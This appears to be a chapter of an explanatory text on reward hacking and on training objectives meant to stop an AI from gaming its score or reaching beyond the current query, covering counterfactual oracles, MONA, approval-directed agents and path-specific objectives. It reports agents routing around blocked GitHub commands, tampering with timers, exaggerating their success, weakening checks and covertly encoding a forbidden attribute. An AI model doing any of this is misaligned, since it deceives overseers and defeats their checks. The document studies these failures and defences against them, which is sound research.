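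Reinforcement can also make a learned trick look like score-seeking. Suppose a model happens to fool a test by copying a trick from a forum. If the trick scores well, training makes it more common, until the model uses it wherever a test looks similar. The model may still have no tendency to look for new ways to raise its score. A better way to check for that tendency is to block the familiar trick and see whether the model tries another method. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, which hosts the solutions to some tests, the team's agents tried other commands to get around the block. This is evidence that the agents were doing something more flexible than repeating a memorized trick.

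It is unclear whether more capable models hack more often. Rogero lists one benchmark on which they hacked less overall, and two other reports that found the opposite, each with an exception for one company's models.

There is also substantial evidence of models staying within their task. METR detected no reward hacking in about 99 percent of o3's attempts and no successful tampering in 19 of the 24 runs with the timer. Even a system with a strong preference for using computation need not seek more than it has been allowed. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), agents that reasoned explicitly about which work was worth doing used more of their allowance than other agents and performed better in every matched comparison at the main budget settings.

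Rogero cites an analysis by Transluce, a research organization, of real coding sessions. It found that agents often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, though it classed only nearly 2 percent of sessions as severe. A model can thus keep habits that scored well in training even when nobody is scoring it.

All these rates depend on detection, because a hack that the evaluators miss counts as an honest success. The 99 percent is therefore an upper limit on good behavior. To check how well automated monitors work, METR (2025) collected hand-reviewed transcripts, with confirmed harmless runs for comparison. In a 2026 post, METR says it is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR adds that it could become more worried if later models appeared to misbehave much less, since they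 might have learned to avoid being caught.

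## Designs that try to keep the objective within one query

Monitoring may catch a model that tampers with its timer, but tampering still raises the model's score. Some researchers have therefore looked for objectives and training methods that don't reward a controller for affecting anything outside the current query.

Two earlier cases can test these proposals. In one, the two-option program has time for only one simulated trial but can extend its own time limit to allow three, for a gain of about 0.015. In the other, a route planner can give a curt answer that lowers its score by 0.05 now but raises it by 0.01 on each later query. The program's gain comes from the current query and the planner's from later ones, so a design can remove one incentive and leave the other.

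### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

An oracle influences the world mainly through its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle" that can earn reward only when nobody reads its answer.

After the oracle answers, a random process determines whether the answer is erased. Usually it isn't, and the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero before reading the answer. When the answer is erased, no person ever sees it. An automated system compares it with what later happens in the world and gives the oracle its reward.

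Suppose the question is about a number F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle answers o. Let E be the erasure, and let I_E be 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle gets the highest expected score by giving its true expectation of F. With the common rule −(F − o)², the expected reward is

E[R] = P(E) × E[−(F − o)² | E]

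When E happens, nobody has read o, so o can't have changed F and affects the reward only through its distance from F. The best answer is therefore E[F | E], the expected profit in a world where nobody sees the forecast. If people do read the answer, the reward is fixed at zero, so the oracle gains nothing from how they react. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume that at least one answer would lead people to release the oracle. Even then, the oracle has no reason to give that answer.

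In the credit example, a bank that never sees the forecast charges its ordinary rate, and the applicant has a 50 percent chance of defaulting. A counterfactual oracle therefore answers 50 percent, whereas a forecaster scored on the accuracy of its published forecast would answer 95 percent.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, each company earned between 0 and 25. If people read it, the company earned 70 percent of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. A network scored on published forecasts should answer 10.5 for this company, because publishing that forecast makes the company earn 10.5. The counterfactual network learned to answer 6. Its error fell to zero on erased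 forecasts but not on published ones.

People sometimes want a forecast for a world without the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants predictions that turn out false because people act on them. But this kind of forecast misleads the thousand drivers who all ask about the back road. If they would take the main road without advice, the oracle correctly finds that the empty back road takes 30 minutes. They then all take the back road and spend 50 minutes on it.

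The design also limits which questions people can ask. An automated system must be able to check the answer after an erasure, so a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if someone then tests the treatment. The operators also can't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might foresee this and predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model. This avoids discarding real answers, but the forecasts depend on how well that model represents a world without those answers.

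A metalevel controller for such an oracle needs a different time penalty. Suppose the random process erases 1 percent of answers, and a first simulated trial would improve the expected score on those answers by 0.083. Since only erased answers are scored, the trial raises the expected score per query by 0.00083. If the designer deducts 0.001 per trial on every query, the oracle will answer without running any trials. The designer can correct this by deducting the penalty only when the answer is erased.

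The counterfactual reward removes the planner's reason to be curt, since the oracle gets no reward when someone reads its answer. The program still has a reason to extend its time limit, because more trials also make erased answers more accurate. Even a small gain in accuracy is enough if there is no reason against extending the limit. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule out such extensions by assuming that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers.

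### Ending the sum with the episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent whose answers remain readable but which chooses its actions to maximize its total reward for the current episode only. The agent exchanges text with a human operator in a sealed room, and the operator gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining steps earn zero.

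Whatever the operator does outside the room comes too late to affect that total, so the agent gains nothing by persuading the operator to buy it computers or do anything else there. A planner with this objective wouldn't give the curt answer if the easier questions came in later episodes. But if an episode included more than five of the easier questions, the planner would again have an incentive to give it.

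Cohen and colleagues set a time limit for each episode, but an agent that could extend it would have more steps in which to earn reward. They claim only that any power the agent seeks stays within the room. That does not rule out extending a limit stored on the agent's own computer, because the computer is in the room.

Cohen and colleagues' formal result concerns the agent's beliefs about how its rewards arise. The agent has to learn this, and it might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory finally stores. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the correct one does. The agent could then try to trick the operator into having someone alter that number after the episode. They conclude that "nice" properties of a causal diagram don't by themselves guarantee that the agent behaves well.

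Their solution is to make the agent favor models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that an accurate model needs more memory if it includes effects of outside events on the current rewards. Under this assumption, their Theorem 5 shows that the agent will eventually plan only with models in which outside events don't affect those rewards, with a probability that approaches one as the penalty for memory increases. As evidence for the assumption, they report that successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This is suggestive, but it doesn't test the specific comparison on which the theorem depends.

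Another theorem shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. Both theorems concern the long run, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments for the period before that. Nobody could run the agent, because it has to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

The operator also has to reward an answer before leaving the room, so the reward can't depend on how the answer works out in the world. This gives the agent an incentive to be convincing, and it will be correct only as far as the operator can tell correct answers from convincing ones that are wrong. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure tolerable because people survive it and can try again, for example by using a later episode to ask for the best argument against an earlier proposal.

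### Optimizing one step at a time

Within an episode, Cohen and colleagues' agent can still plan as far ahead as it likes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, reduce the horizon to a single step. MONA is a training method from Google DeepMind whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, the reward for an action is

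r = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Rewards from later steps never count towards an earlier action. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer recognizes as useful. Using causal influence diagrams, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an instrumental control incentive on its current state, reward and approval, but none on later states or rewards.

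They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write ten test cases, then a program that passes them | Repeats one trivial test and writes a program that passes only that test | Writes more varied tests and mostly working programs |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hides the nationality in the tone of the summary | Decides without the nationality |
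| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes | Pushes in one box |

In the programming task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model earned reward for test cases that were valid and correct, but not for how much they covered. Given a list-sorting problem, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

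For the loan task, the researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. The model gained 1 for a correct decision and lost 1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The MONA model scored about that, while the ordinarily trained one scored higher. Another language model checked the summaries for references to nationality and found almost none. The hidden signal was in the wording, which was more negative about an English applicant than about a Welsh one with the same finances. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still hid it, so the monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment.

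The box task took place on a small grid, where the researchers could vary the horizon. Agents that optimized a single step pushed in one box, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons they still performed well without hacking.

These results show that the method can work, but the researchers built the tasks so that a multi-step hack was available. Both language model tasks also had only two steps. In a fourth setting, agents could have earned more by colluding across a series of auctions, but ordinary training never settled on collusion either, so the comparison was inconclusive.

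For MONA to work, the overseer has to judge whether a step seems sensible without seeing how it turns out. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers instead based the approval on the decision that a frozen model made after reading the summary, and the agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, this time for the frozen model to pick up.

The designer of a question-answering tool must also decide how much counts as one step. If a step covers a whole query, the planner gains nothing if later questions are easier, but the program can still extend its time limit and use the extra trials within the same step. If every operation is a separate step, extending the limit earns no immediate reward because the benefit comes from later trials. The program would then extend the limit only if the overseer approved.

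Short steps can make a controller stop too early, as it does in the two-option problem when it treats each trial as its last. Good approval can prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the value of continuing optimally. If it equals the value of continuing as some expert would, MONA does at least as well as the expert.

But an overseer won't approve a step if they don't see its value. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues expect that MONA would rarely, if ever, learn such a move. Writing before the attack on Hugging Face, they didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they considered those systems too weak and the stakes too low to justify the loss.

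MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. For example, a model could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues reply that such hacks are often easier to detect, and that designers should make each step small enough to evaluate accurately. They also acknowledge an objection from Richard Ngo, who argues that a model trained one step at a time could still learn to optimize for its own ends while it runs. MONA removes a training incentive to plan hacks, but it can't guarantee that the model won't plan them.

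### Thoughts an overseer would approve

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2014 that approval could replace goals. In his essay *Approval directed agents*, a human called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

The same rule can select computations. Arthur would analyze the back road because Hugh would consider it worth thinking about. Arthur wouldn't work out how to get easier questions from the driver, or run code that extends its time limit, if Hugh would disapprove. This removes both incentives, provided Hugh understands what each computation does. If the code that extends the limit looked like routine bookkeeping, he might approve it.

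This departs from Russell and Wefald's theory because Hugh's rating applies to the computation itself, like the values that TEIRESIAS gave to its rules. If Hugh likes thoroughness, Arthur will analyze even the coast road. Approval can create preferences at the metalevel that don't exist at the object level.

Arthur picks the action it estimates Hugh would rate highest after long consideration. Unlike the planner that tells drivers what they want to hear, it therefore gains nothing by flattering the real Hugh. But its estimates can be wrong, and picking the highest one tends to favor actions that Arthur overrates.

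The essay acknowledges that Arthur isn't optimal. If Hugh doesn't see why a chess move is good, Arthur will play a worse one. When Arthur chooses computations, there are also too many choices for Hugh to rate. A chess program may examine millions of positions, so Arthur has to generalize from the few Hugh does rate. But nobody has to write down a goal that remains safe however cleverly the system pursues it. Hugh only has to judge the next step, and he can correct mistakes as they happen.

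### Leaving a path out of the score

Approval protects the time limit only if the overseer notices that a step would extend it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes leaving such an effect out of the score. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. A path-specific objective ignores any effect an action has on the reward through the delicate part, whereas an ordinary objective counts all of the action's effects on the reward.

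For the two-option program, the designer can treat the time limit this way:

```
choice → trials run → answer → score                 counted
choice → time limit → trials run → answer → score    not counted
```

To leave out the path through the time limit, the designer scores each choice as if the limit were what it would have been under some default choice. If a is the program's choice, ā is the default and Z is the time limit, the score is

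U(a, Z(ā))

Suppose the default is to leave the limit unchanged. Extending it and running three trials would actually be worth about 0.597. If the score is calculated as if there were still time for only one trial, the same plan is worth at most 0.582, which the program can get without extending the limit. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent optimizing such an objective has no instrumental control incentive on Z. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects this to intention by proving that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility.

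The agent still responds when the delicate part changes for other reasons. In Farquhar and colleagues' example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person blocks the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10, while an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path and earns 1. If the person falls in without being pushed, the second agent takes the short path. Similarly, the two-option program would use a longer time limit if an operator granted one.

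But the agent also has no reason to avoid changing the delicate part. Farquhar and colleagues therefore need that part to be "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. The time limit is probably stable, since few computations would change it by accident. A user's next query is much less stable, because any answer can affect what the user asks next.

They tested this in the simulated news service from Krueger and colleagues' work on auto-induced distributional shift, treating users' interests as the delicate part. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in those interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to training time. Interests still drifted because drift is built into the simulation, and even random recommendations caused some.

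Their results also help explain why moving programs between copies of the environment worked poorly there. The copies diverge over time, so a program's new environment no longer shows what would have happened without its earlier actions. The moves slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because they made the recommender more accurate.

The main practical difficulty is estimating what would have happened under the default. When effects extend over more than one step, experiments alone can't reveal this, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. They can rerun a program under its original time limit, but they need a model to estimate what the user would have asked next after a different answer.

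### Budgets and lists fixed from outside

A simpler way to protect the time limit is to give the controller no means of changing it, as Drexler suggests for a tool's assigned resources. This leaves the objective unchanged, so the protection fails if the controller gains a way to change the limit.

A designer can make a fixed budget limit the objective by building it into the score. For example, the scorer could record which option the program rates highest when the original time runs out, and ignore any later answer. Extending the time limit then can't raise the score. This has the same effect as leaving out the path through the time limit, and the designer doesn't have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. However, the program must not be able to alter the scorer's clock, and a good answer that arrives a second late gets no credit. As with a time penalty, the unit matters. With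 a budget in seconds, a faster processor would still help, and with a budget in trials, the score wouldn't reflect how long the user waits. Neither version affects the curt planner, which answers well within the time.

A designer can also restrict the controller to a list of computations that have no external effects, as the standard theory does, and leave off anything that extends the time limit. In their paper on MONA, Farquhar and colleagues call limits on actions a sensible precaution in low-risk settings but consider them unsuitable for general-purpose AI. There are usually many ways to reach the same result, so excluding every dangerous one is hard. A strict list also excludes useful operations, such as searching the web.

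To protect the next query, the designer also has to restrict the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a "low-bandwidth oracle" that chooses from a short list of answers its operators consider safe. A route planner of this kind could reply only "main road", "back road" or "coast road", so it couldn't be curt or misstate when check-in closes. But it could still name a slower road if that led to easier questions later, so Armstrong and O'Rourke call it crucial that the reward cover only the next answer.

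Short answers can also combine into a long one. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if the operators can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. Otherwise, each oracle might contribute half of a harmful message.

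People always read these answers, unlike the counterfactual oracle's, so a forecast can still make itself true. A bank that allows only "will default" and "won't default" could still get "will default", which would ruin the applicant and make the forecast correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people learn it. One driver's question about which of three roads is fastest meets this condition, but if a thousand drivers ask at once, they could all take the recommended road and slow it down.
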